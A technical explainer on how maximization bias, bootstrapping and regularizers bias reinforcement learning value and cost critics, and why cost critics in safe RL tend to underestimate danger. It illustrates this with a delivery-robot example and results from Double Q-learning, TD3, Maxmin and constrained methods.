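# How exploration bonuses and regularizers bias an agent's learned judgments of risk

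## How a learning agent comes to hold a judgment of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers use it for game playing, robotics, network control and training language models. The agent usually judges risk using learned estimates rather than a list of dangers. These estimates predict how much reward will follow an action or, in designs built for safety, how much harm. An estimate that understates the risk is overconfident, and an agent that acts on it will take chances its designers would have refused.

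The error in these estimates comes partly from limited data, which can make them too high or too low, and partly from the training method, which biases them in a particular direction. Most methods look for the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions the agent has overrated by accident. Many also use a regularizer, an extra term that steers what the agent learns, to reward random behaviour (entropy regularization). Some add a reward for visiting unfamiliar situations (an exploration bonus). Whether a given shift makes danger look smaller depends on what the agent is estimating, so the definitions of these estimates come first.

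### Values, and how an agent learns them

At each step the agent observes a state (a description of its present situation), picks an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. The rule by which it picks is its policy, written $\pi$, and the rule may involve chance. The agent tries to maximize the return,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the sum matters more than the next reward with a drone that provides wireless coverage on a low battery. Hovering over a dense crowd of users pays best right now; flying off to recharge may pay best over the whole mission.

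The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write it as

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots \mid s, a, \pi\right].$$

The agent stores estimates of the true Q-values, in a table if the problem is small and in a neural network otherwise. This table or network is called the critic.

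To learn the estimates, the agent exploits a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. After each step it nudges the old estimate towards that sum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\eta$ is a step size. (Q-learning, a widely used variant, replaces $Q(s',a')$ with the highest estimate among the next actions.) Updating an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping, and it spreads errors from one state to others. The older method of dynamic programming uses known transition probabilities, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has only the transitions it has sampled (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). If the sample contains no accidents,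 the critic has no data on them to learn from.

A delivery robot at a junction can cross a wet floor or take a dry detour, and neither choice earns an immediate reward. On the wet floor, it delivers its parcel nine times in ten, for a reward of 10, and falls one time in ten, for a reward of −50. The detour always ends in a late delivery, for a reward of 5. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8. The true value of crossing the wet floor is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. One step earlier, at the junction, the wet floor is worth $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ and the detour is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so the robot should take the detour.

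Suppose the robot learns from experience, with all estimates starting at 0 and a step size of 0.5, and takes the shortcut three times. On the first trip it delivers, and the wet-floor estimate rises to 5. On the second trip the junction estimate moves halfway towards $0.8 \times 5$, to 2; then the robot falls, and the wet-floor estimate drops to −22.5. The fall doesn't affect the junction estimate until the third trip, when that estimate moves halfway from 2 towards $0.8 \times (-22.5) = -18$, to −8. The effect of an accident spreads back one step per visit, though methods that replay stored experience shorten the lag. With many visits and a shrinking step size, the wet-floor estimate settles at 4 and the junction estimate at 3.2.

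The estimates may also settle on the wrong values. If something holds the wet-floor estimate at 6 instead of 4, the junction estimate for the shortcut becomes 4.8, which is higher than the detour's 4. The error of 2 in the wet-floor estimate causes an error of 1.6 at the junction, enough to make the robot choose the shortcut over the detour.

### Two places to put the danger

In this example, danger enters the reward as a penalty, and the robot has no separate estimate of it. A value of 3.2 could describe a risky trip with a good fee or a safe trip with a poor one, and the robot cannot tell which. The penalty also has to be about right. At 50 the detour has the higher value, at 40 the two routes are equal, and at 30 the shortcut is better, since $9 - 3$ is more than 5. A designer who wants no more than one fall in twenty trips cannot work out the figure of 40 from that limit without already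 knowing how slippery the floor is and what a late delivery is worth. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, makes the general argument that designers cannot verify before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty can leave the agent unable to learn anything.

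They propose a separate account for harm. The environment issues a cost alongside the reward, and the designer fixes a cost limit $d$. The agent then faces a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and the expected total cost under the policy. The usual way to solve it brings back a penalty, but one that training adjusts. The agent maximizes $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$, and the weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, follows the rule

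$$\lambda \leftarrow \left[\lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_c - d)\right]_+ .$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while cost exceeds the limit, falls while cost is below it, and never goes below zero. Bista calls it a learned price of constraint violation. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the fine is fixed in advance. The constrained version instead starts from an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it.

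In the robot example, the reward now omits the penalty for falling, and each fall instead has a cost of 1. At the junction, the shortcut has an expected reward of 7.2 and an expected cost of 0.08, against 4 and 0 for the detour. The limit $d$ is 0.04. The shortcut looks better as long as $7.2 - 0.08\lambda$ exceeds 4, so until $\lambda$ reaches 40. This is the same figure as before, but this time nobody had to guess it. At $\lambda = 40$ the two routes tie, and the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on every second trip.

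The constraint still lets the robot cross the wet floor on half its trips, with the full one-in-ten risk of a fall each time. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that methods of this family bound only the expected cumulative cost, so they provide safety only on average.

With more actions, their ranking depends on $\lambda$, the weight given to cost. Bista gives three options for a drone in a congested area, each with its reward and cost relative to the policy's average in that state. Flying to the busiest spot at high power has a reward of +5.2 and a cost of +1.4, hovering has +2.8 and +0.2, and heading for the charger has +0.7 and −0.5. If each option's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, the busy spot ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 2, hovering between 2 and 3, and the charger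 above 3. (Bista's table, with $\lambda = 4$, selects hovering and keeps the charger as a fallback, although the charger has the highest score.) If the agent underestimates the busy spot's extra cost as 0.5 instead of 1.4, the most dangerous option moves from last place to first at $\lambda = 4$.

### What a cost critic predicts

The agent needs a forecast of each action's future cost, which a second critic provides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) gives an example of why checking only the present step is not enough. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe in the moment but leave too little distance to stop once the light turns red.

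Cost critics differ in the quantity they predict. In the constrained problem as Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the cost critic is a Q-value with costs in place of rewards, $Q_c(s,a)$, next to the ordinary $Q_r(s,a)$. Other designs predict the chance of failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic with its own Bellman equation,

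$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. (Despite the subscript, a high value means danger.) The agent then refuses any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

Ascari and colleagues instead train a critic to predict the probability that a whole manoeuvre ends without a violation. Their training target multiplies the safety of the present step by the predicted safety of the remaining steps, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and the critic's predictions do too if they start in that range. On a simulated city map, an agent that learned such a critic during training committed 87% fewer violations than the same kind of agent without one.

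A safety critic's output can lie between 0 and 1 without being a correct probability, though. In *EigenSafe* (2025), Jang, Park and colleagues object that many learned safety critics produce surrogate scores with no fixed relation to the actual chance of staying safe. They also point out that, over an unlimited horizon, the probability of never failing is typically zero from every starting state unless some policy can make the system almost surely safe. A useful critic therefore needs a finite horizon, a discount or some other way to compare states that would all fail eventually.

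### Ranking and level

An agent uses its reward critic to compare actions. Adding 3 to both of the robot's reward estimates raises them from 7.2 and 4 to 10.2 and 7, but the gap stays the same, and so does the robot's choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about overestimation in general, writing that they would not expect uniformly higher values to make a policy worse. Errors become a problem when they are uneven, as with the wet-floor estimate of 6 above, and in practice they do differ across states and actions.

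The cost critic needs to be more accurate, because the training rule compares its output with the fixed limit $d$. Wu and colleagues stress that reward estimates far from the true values can still help if they preserve the correct order, whereas a slight error in the cost estimate can push the multiplier the wrong way. Suppose the robot's cost critic estimates the shortcut's cost at 0.03 when the true cost is 0.08. The critic still ranks the shortcut as more dangerous than the detour, but 0.03 is below the limit of 0.04, so the multiplier falls, eventually to zero, and the robot takes the shortcut on every trip. Its true cost is then twice the limit, even though the constraint appears satisfied in the training log. If instead a policy is safe but its estimated cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises unnecessarily and the robot makes fewer deliveries.

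Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, avoid part of this problem. They train teams of agents largely inside a learned simulator but set the penalty weight from the cost of real episodes, so uniformly rescaling the predicted cost doesn't change the agents' behaviour. The robot with the faulty critic would measure a true cost of 0.08, and the penalty weight would rise past 40 to about 107, the point at which even a predicted cost of 0.03 makes the shortcut no better than the detour.

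This seems a real improvement, but a single penalty weight cannot correct a critic that underrates one hazard and gets another right. The weight also needs time to rise. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's control tasks, it rose too slowly to meet a tight limit, and a step size ten times larger met the limit but reduced reward. Nor does the fix help a filter like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, which compares the estimate directly with a fixed threshold and has no adaptive weight.

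### Bias and its sign

A critic's bias is its estimate minus the average outcome over many test episodes under the same policy. Wu and colleagues average the discounted cost over 100 test episodes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000, and found that cost critics' estimates were well below the true cost during training. The number of episodes matters when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes will show no failures about 37% of the time.

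A risk estimate also depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if a safety critic is trained on everything the agent has ever done, the data will include the agent's early, reckless phase. The critic then rates even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless ones followed it in the data. Its risk estimates may be accurate for the old mixture of policies but far too high for the current one.

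Bias is also defined by an average, so most agents can be overconfident even when there is no bias. After five crossings of the wet floor, 59% of robots will have seen no fall, and those that estimate the crossing's value by averaging their experience will put it at 10 instead of 4. The robots that did fall will have estimates far below 4, and the average across all the robots will be exactly 4.

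An optimistic bias makes an action look better or safer than it is, and its sign depends on the quantity:

| Quantity the critic predicts | Optimistic bias | Pessimistic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward | positive | negative |
| Future cost, or probability of failure | negative | positive |
| Probability of staying safe | positive | negative |

### Errors, changed objectives and attitudes to risk

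A critic's estimate can differ from the average outcome without being wrong, because its designers may have trained it on a different objective. Srinivasan and colleagues, for instance, train their policy on reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, weighted by a temperature $\alpha$. A value that includes this entropy term, called a soft value, can exceed the task reward and still be correct for the sum it describes. Exploration bonuses raise values in a similar way, and van Hasselt and colleagues caution against confusing them with overestimation. A bonus goes to actions whose value is uncertain, whereas overestimation appears after the update, on actions the agent treats as known.

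The designers may also want the agent to weigh bad outcomes more heavily than their frequency warrants. One common tool is conditional value at risk, which Ray and colleagues describe as the expected total cost over a chosen fraction of worst-case outcomes. If cost is measured in falls and discounting is ignored, the wet floor has an average cost of 0.1 per crossing, but an average of 1 over the worst tenth of crossings. A robot that acts on the second figure has a deliberate attitude to risk, not a mistaken estimate of how often it will fall, and more data will not remove that attitude.

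An evaluator can tell these cases apart by scoring test episodes on the quantity the critic was supposed to predict; any gap that remains is error. If that quantity includes an entropy term or a bonus, counting it in the outcomes removes the gap that came from the changed objective. If it is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, a correct tail-risk estimate will match that average in the test episodes.

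A critic that passes this test can still mislead the people who use it. In the failure critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, the discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ lowers the value given to distant accidents. With a discount of 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in twenty steps gets a value of 0.12. That is correct for a discounted quantity, but if someone has set the threshold at 0.2 assuming the values are ordinary probabilities, the agent will go ahead despite the certain fall.

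## Maximization bias: why the best-looking option is overrated

A critic can be right on average about every action and still overrate the action the agent picks. Suppose the delivery robot can choose among three wet corridors instead of one wet floor. Each corridor has the same odds as before and so is worth 4, while the dry detour is worth 5. The robot crosses each corridor five times and averages the rewards, so each fall lowers that corridor's estimate by 12 from a maximum of 10. The estimates for any one corridor are right on average. But 93% of robots never fall in at least one corridor, and all of them prefer such a corridor to the detour. The highest of the three estimates averages 9.2, 5.2 more than any corridor is worth.

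This upward error is maximization bias. It comes from choosing among estimates, so checking each corridor's estimate separately would not reveal it.

### The inequality and its size

Write $\hat Q(a)$ for the noisy estimate of action $a$. In every sample, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action $k$. The same must then hold on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_a \hat Q(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat Q(k)]$. Since this is true for every $k$, it is true for the best one:

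$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(a)\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(a)\right].$$

If each estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action. The two sides are equal only when the same action has the highest estimate, or ties for it, in every sample. The inequality does not require independent errors, but the size of the bias depends on how the errors are related. If all three corridor estimates always shared the same error, there would be no bias.

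Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The EA Forum's topic entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example. Three options are each truly worth 0, and an analyst's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85, so the analyst expects, on average, about 0.85 from an option worth 0.

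The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's figures. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. At a separation of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54. The 0.22 is how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the *best* option, and the remaining 0.32 is the value the analyst loses by sometimes choosing a worse one. The 0.54 is the relevant figure for overconfidence because it measures the error about the action the agent is about to take.

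When the true values are equal, doubling the noise doubles the bias. Adding options also increases it. With normal errors of unit size, the bias is 0.56 for two equal options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case of $m$ equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$:

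$$b = \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

This maximum bias is $\varepsilon/3$ for two actions and $0.82\varepsilon$ for ten. They expected the bias to be close to this maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and much smaller in board games, where few moves are good.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that the effect does not depend on these assumptions about the errors. If $m$ actions have the same true value, and their errors sum to zero but have a mean square of $C > 0$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With two actions, for example, the errors must be $+x$ and $-x$, and the highest estimate is the one with error $+x$.

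They also produced the bias without random noise. They fitted a polynomial to the exact values of each of ten equally good actions, leaving out different points for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the sampled points exactly but erred more between them, and the overestimation got worse. So noise-free data do not remove the bias if the critic has to generalize to situations it has not seen.

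### How bootstrapping accumulates the error

Q-learning updates each estimate towards the highest estimate in the next state, so the bias enters again at every update. Suppose the maximum adds the same bias $b$ in every state. If the value estimates are already too high by $e$, the highest estimate in the next state is too high by $e + b$, and the update passes on $\gamma(e+b)$. The excess stops growing when $e = \gamma(e+b)$, which gives

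$$e = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the excess is $0.9b$ after one round of updates, $1.71b$ after two and about $5.9b$ after ten, and it approaches a limit of $9b$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the limit is $99b$.

The formula assumes that the task never ends and that the bias is the same everywhere and never fades. If episodes are short, the sum has fewer terms. The robot's junction is one step from the corridors, so it inherits a bias of only $0.8 \times 5.2$, or about 4.1. If the critic is a table and the agent keeps visiting every action with a shrinking step size, the noise and the bias both fade away. A neural network usually retains some error, so $b$ does not go to zero.

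Thrun and Schwartz showed that even a constant excess $b$ can change how an agent ranks its actions. Their agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The action that enters the goal is worth 1, and the action one step earlier should be worth $\gamma$, but its biased estimate is $\gamma(1+b)$. If that estimate exceeds 1, the agent rates the earlier action above entering the goal. They therefore expected Q-learning to fail whenever $\gamma > 1/(1+b)$. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the limit on $\gamma$ is about 0.94. For 60-step paths with five actions, a related bound requires the critic's errors to stay below 0.0094, under 1% of the reward.

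They tested this with a simulated robot that earned +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. With the best of the six function approximators they tried, learning failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, the estimates were often at least 10 above their targets, although no return could be higher than 1.

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues measured overestimation on a much larger scale in DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a deep neural network learns to play Atari games from the screen. They compared DQN's average value estimate with the discounted return its final policy earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games they tested, even though the games were deterministic and so added no noise. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the plot needed a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped as the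 overestimation set in. In Pong, however, DQN overestimated slightly and still played optimally.

### Selecting with one estimate, evaluating with another

The error arises because the agent uses the same numbers to choose an action and to value it. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and training them on different experiences. To update $Q_1$, the agent finds the best next action according to $Q_1$ but takes that action's value from $Q_2$:

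$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big) - Q_1(s,a)\right].$$

The agent updates $Q_2$ the same way with the roles reversed, and at each step it chooses which of the two to update by a coin toss.

In the corridor example, the robot would make two sets of five crossings per corridor. It would still tend to pick a corridor where, in the first set, it never fell. But the falls in the second set are independent of that choice, so the second estimate averages 4 and the robot correctly prefers the detour.

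An independent estimate of the chosen action's value is unbiased. It can still be lower on average than the value of the best action, because the agent sometimes chooses a worse one. In Smith and Winkler's example, this difference is the −0.32 given above when the options' true values are 1 apart, and zero when they are equal.

In practice, critics are rarely independent. Double DQN, the version van Hasselt and colleagues built for deep networks, selects the action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. DQN already keeps this copy to steady its targets. Double DQN brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Scores fell on some games, including Centipede, which dropped from 63% to 21%.

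An older copy of a network still shares most of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it overestimated action values in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents never earned any reward. Their method trains two value functions, each of which evaluates actions for the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored better in 47, but it still overestimated.

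In that method, the two value functions share most of one network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave them separate networks, the estimates fell further, often below the true returns. When each network also had its own store of experience, the estimates fell again and scores dropped substantially. Reducing the critic's bias did not reliably improve learning, at least in these games.

Larger sets of actions worsen both Q-learning's overestimation and Double Q-learning's underestimation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested both methods in a single state where every action had a true value of 0 and very noisy rewards. As the number of actions grew from 20 to 80, Q-learning's highest estimate rose further above 0 and Double Q-learning's fell further below it. The simple calculation predicts no bias for Double Q-learning when all actions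 are equal, so something in the learning process must be causing the underestimation. One plausible cause is that the agent stops trying actions whose early results were bad and never corrects those low estimates. Li and colleagues attribute it to a growing gap between the two tables' estimates of the same action.

### Taking the lower of two critics

A robot that controls its motors with continuous torques cannot list every action and pick the one with the highest estimate. Such agents usually have a separate policy network, the actor, which is trained to favour actions with higher value estimates from the critic. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed that this produces the same bias. A small step along the slope of the critic's estimates raises the estimated value at least as much as a step along the slope of the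 true value would, but raises the true value no more. The critic therefore overestimates the value after the step, unless its estimates were too low to begin with.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured the effect on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. It compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes for DDPG, a leading method at the time, and found clear overestimation. Using Double DQN's solution barely helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and older networks give nearly the same estimates. Training two separate actors and critics reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it.

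Their algorithm, TD3, therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target for both:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right),$$

where $a'$ is the actor's choice (plus a little random noise, to smooth the estimates). The actor trains against $Q_1$ alone.

Smith and Winkler's three equal options give a rough idea of the bias that remains after taking the minimum of two critics. The agent picks the option that $Q_1$ rates highest, and that rating averages 0.85. If the critics' errors are independent, $Q_2$'s rating of the same option averages 0. The higher of the two ratings is then the largest of four independent draws, which averages 1.03, so the lower one averages $0.85 + 0 - 1.03 = -0.18$. If the critics always agreed, taking the minimum would change nothing and the bias would remain at +0.85. TD3's critics learn from the same data and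 targets, so their errors are probably partly correlated, and the sign of the remaining bias depends on how strongly.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept some underestimation. They argue that the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so these errors spread less than overestimates do. When they removed only the minimum from TD3, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d. It rose slightly on HalfCheetah.

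"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" also points out that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates favours states whose estimates have little variance, and it describes the resulting updates as safer. They are safer only with respect to estimation error. If a robot has crossed a slippery floor a thousand times, the two critics' estimates will be nearly the same, and taking the minimum will subtract almost nothing, however often the robot falls.

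### Maxmin Q-learning and a bias that designers can set

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turned the number of estimates into a control. The agent keeps $N$ estimates of every action, takes the lowest of the $N$ for each action, and then picks the action for which this lowest estimate is highest. One estimate gives ordinary Q-learning. For $M$ equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the bias in the target is

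$$\gamma\tau\left[1 - 2t_{MN}\right], \qquad t_{MN} = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \frac{k}{k + 1/N}.$$

The bias falls from Thrun and Schwartz's value at $N = 1$ towards $-\gamma\tau$ as $N$ grows. The table gives this bias and those of the other methods under the same assumptions, before discounting and for $\tau = 1$.

| Method | 3 equal actions | 8 equal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +0.50 | +0.78 |
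| Double Q-learning | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of two critics | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Maxmin, 2 estimates | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| Maxmin, 3 estimates | −0.16 | +0.13 |
| Maxmin, 4 estimates | −0.31 | −0.06 |

If the data is split among the $N$ estimates, each is based on less data, so $\tau$ grows with $\sqrt{N}$. This makes these figures larger but doesn't change their signs.

The right $N$ depends on how many actions are close to equal in value. This varies from state to state, so a single setting will produce overestimates in some states and underestimates in others. Lan and colleagues tried values from 2 to 9 in their larger experiments. Maxmin still coped well with noisy rewards. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps at the highest level of added noise, and Maxmin was much more stable than the alternatives.

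### When overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues also built a very small environment to find out whether the bias is always harmful. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which offers eight actions, all with the same noisy reward. Its average is slightly above zero in one version and slightly below in the other. (The paper's text gives the averages as ±1 and a figure caption as ±0.1. The smaller value is more plausible, because with an average of 1 the reward could never be negative.)

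When the noisy state, B, was good, Q-learning found the best policy fastest because its overestimates drew the agent to B. Double Q-learning underestimated B and settled on the wrong policy, while Maxmin moved towards the right one at every $N$ tested. When B was bad, the order was reversed, with Double Q-learning fastest, followed by Maxmin with larger $N$. In this case, though, all the methods, including Q-learning, eventually found the best policy.

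An agent that overrates a place goes there and corrects its estimate with new data, but it stays away from places it underrates, so those errors can last. This asymmetry weakens Fujimoto and colleagues' case for preferring underestimates, at least where the agent still has to discover what is good.

Correcting an overestimate through experience can be dangerous. If the noisy state is a wet corridor, every visit that corrects the estimate risks a fall, and the agent may have to fall several times before the estimate comes down. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot make these visits. When a critic predicts cost, the agent looks for the lowest estimate instead of the highest, so the same mechanism makes the chosen action look too safe.

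### Overestimation without the maximum

Recent work suggests that generalization between similar states can add to the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy estimates. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a self-reinforcing trap. Suppose an agent takes action $a$, earns a reward and lands in a state that looks much like the previous one. Because the network generalizes across similar states, raising the estimate of $a$ in the old state also raises it in the new one. Action $a$ is then likely to have the highest estimate in the new state, which raises the target for the old state further.

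The growth has a limit. If the same transition keeps coming up in training and the maximum always picks $a$, the estimate approaches

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma},$$

the value of earning the reward $r$ at every step forever. For a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 that is 100, even if the agent can earn the reward only once.

Their evidence comes from the Atari game Alien, which has 18 possible actions. In batches of 32 stored transitions, they counted how often the best-rated next action matched the action just taken, and the count was consistently high. This fits the mechanism but doesn't establish it, because in a maze game the right move is often to keep going in the same direction.

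Chen and colleagues find the loop only where the reward is positive. A penalty should not start one, since it also lowers the estimate of $a$ in the next state, and the maximum then comes from another action. If so, the network would overestimate the rewards leading up to an accident but not the penalty for the accident itself. A second critic might not help, because one trained on similar transitions would generalize in much the same way.

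*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard remedies in continuous control also leave some bias: TD3 and soft actor-critic, which both use the lower of two critics' estimates, still overestimate because the policy keeps moving towards errors the critics share. Its alternative method has the critic predict a spread as well as an average, and subtracts a random multiple of that spread from the estimate.

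They warn that too large a penalty can make the agent prefer a worse action, but the numbers in their example don't produce that result. Two actions are truly worth 1 and 2, the critic overrates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. The adjusted estimates are 1.0 and 1.6, so the agent still prefers the better action. The penalty on the better action would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. That could well happen with an action the agent has hardly tried, where the predicted spread is wide.

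## Cost critics that underestimate danger

An agent trained to keep its costs low picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often an action whose cost it has underrated. This is maximization bias with the sign reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat Q_c(a)\right] \le \min_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q_c(a)\right].$$

Suppose an agent has three actions to choose from, each with a true expected cost of 10, and the cost limit is 8, so none is acceptable. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest of the three estimates averages about 7.5, which is below the limit. At least one action appears to satisfy the limit in 58% of samples. With ten such actions, this happens in 95% of samples.

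Bootstrapping enlarges this error just as it enlarges overestimates of reward. With a bias of 2.5 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula for accumulated bias gives a shortfall of about 23, which is more than the true cost of 10. Costs are never negative, so restricting the critic to non-negative outputs would limit the error, but its estimate would still fall to near zero and it would predict little or no danger.

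As with the delivery robot, setting the Lagrange multiplier from the critic's output causes the agent to exceed the cost limit $d$. If the critic underestimates the cost by $u$, training settles at a true cost of $d + u$, which here is 10.5 instead of the permitted 8.

### The lower of two critics is the wrong one for cost

TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimating reward. Doing the same with cost critics makes this problem worse, because a lower cost estimate makes an action look safer. The table shows the effect in the three-action example, assuming that the two critics' errors are independent and the agent picks the action with the lowest cost estimate from critic 1.

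| Cost estimate used for the chosen action | Average (true cost 10, limit 8) |
|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 7.5 |
| Critic 2 | 10.0 |
| Lower of the two | 6.9 |
| Higher of the two | 10.5 |

If the two critics always made the same errors, every row would read 7.5.

Some published code still uses the lower of two cost estimates instead of switching to the higher. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) train two safety critics "with a TD3-style algorithm" and take the minimum, with the stated aim of preventing overestimated costs and overly conservative behaviour. Their agent has a shield, which checks its plans in a learned simulator and hands control to a backup policy when they look unsafe. The shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each and adds the lower of the two critics' estimates of the cost after those steps. It lets the agent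 proceed only if about 99% of the futures look safe. The minimum therefore lowers the estimated cost in both the critics' training targets and the shield's check.

The critics in this design predict costs for a policy that maximizes reward alone, so there was little to bias their estimates downward. Taking the minimum of those estimates creates that bias. With two independent, unbiased critics, the minimum is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true cost, which would turn a true cost of 10 into an average estimate of 8.3 in the example above.

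The shield still helped. With it, violations over 40 million frames fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, in one training run per game. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield only with no shield, so the experiment does not show how many of the remaining violations a maximum would have prevented.

Other implementations treat reward and cost critics differently. Wu and colleagues take the minimum of their two reward critics but never of their cost critics. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses critics that predict a range of outcomes, and on some tasks it discards the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions.

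### What the measurements found

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method that combines soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. It learns from stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy. On two example tasks, the estimated cost was far below the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes, and the agent exceeded its cost limit.

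Gao and colleagues found the same underestimation in two on-policy methods, which learn only from data the current policy has just collected. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps and tries to keep each step within the cost limit. PID-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier with a type of controller used in engineering. In several environments, both methods' cost critics gave estimates consistently and significantly below the average costs measured over 1,000 episodes. CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 in a navigation task with a simulated car, and PID-Lagrangian exceeded it in two running tasks with a speed limit.

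Both papers plot the bias but do not tabulate it, so its sign is better established than its size. They also average over states, so the results do not show whether the critic is equally wrong everywhere or mainly near hazards.

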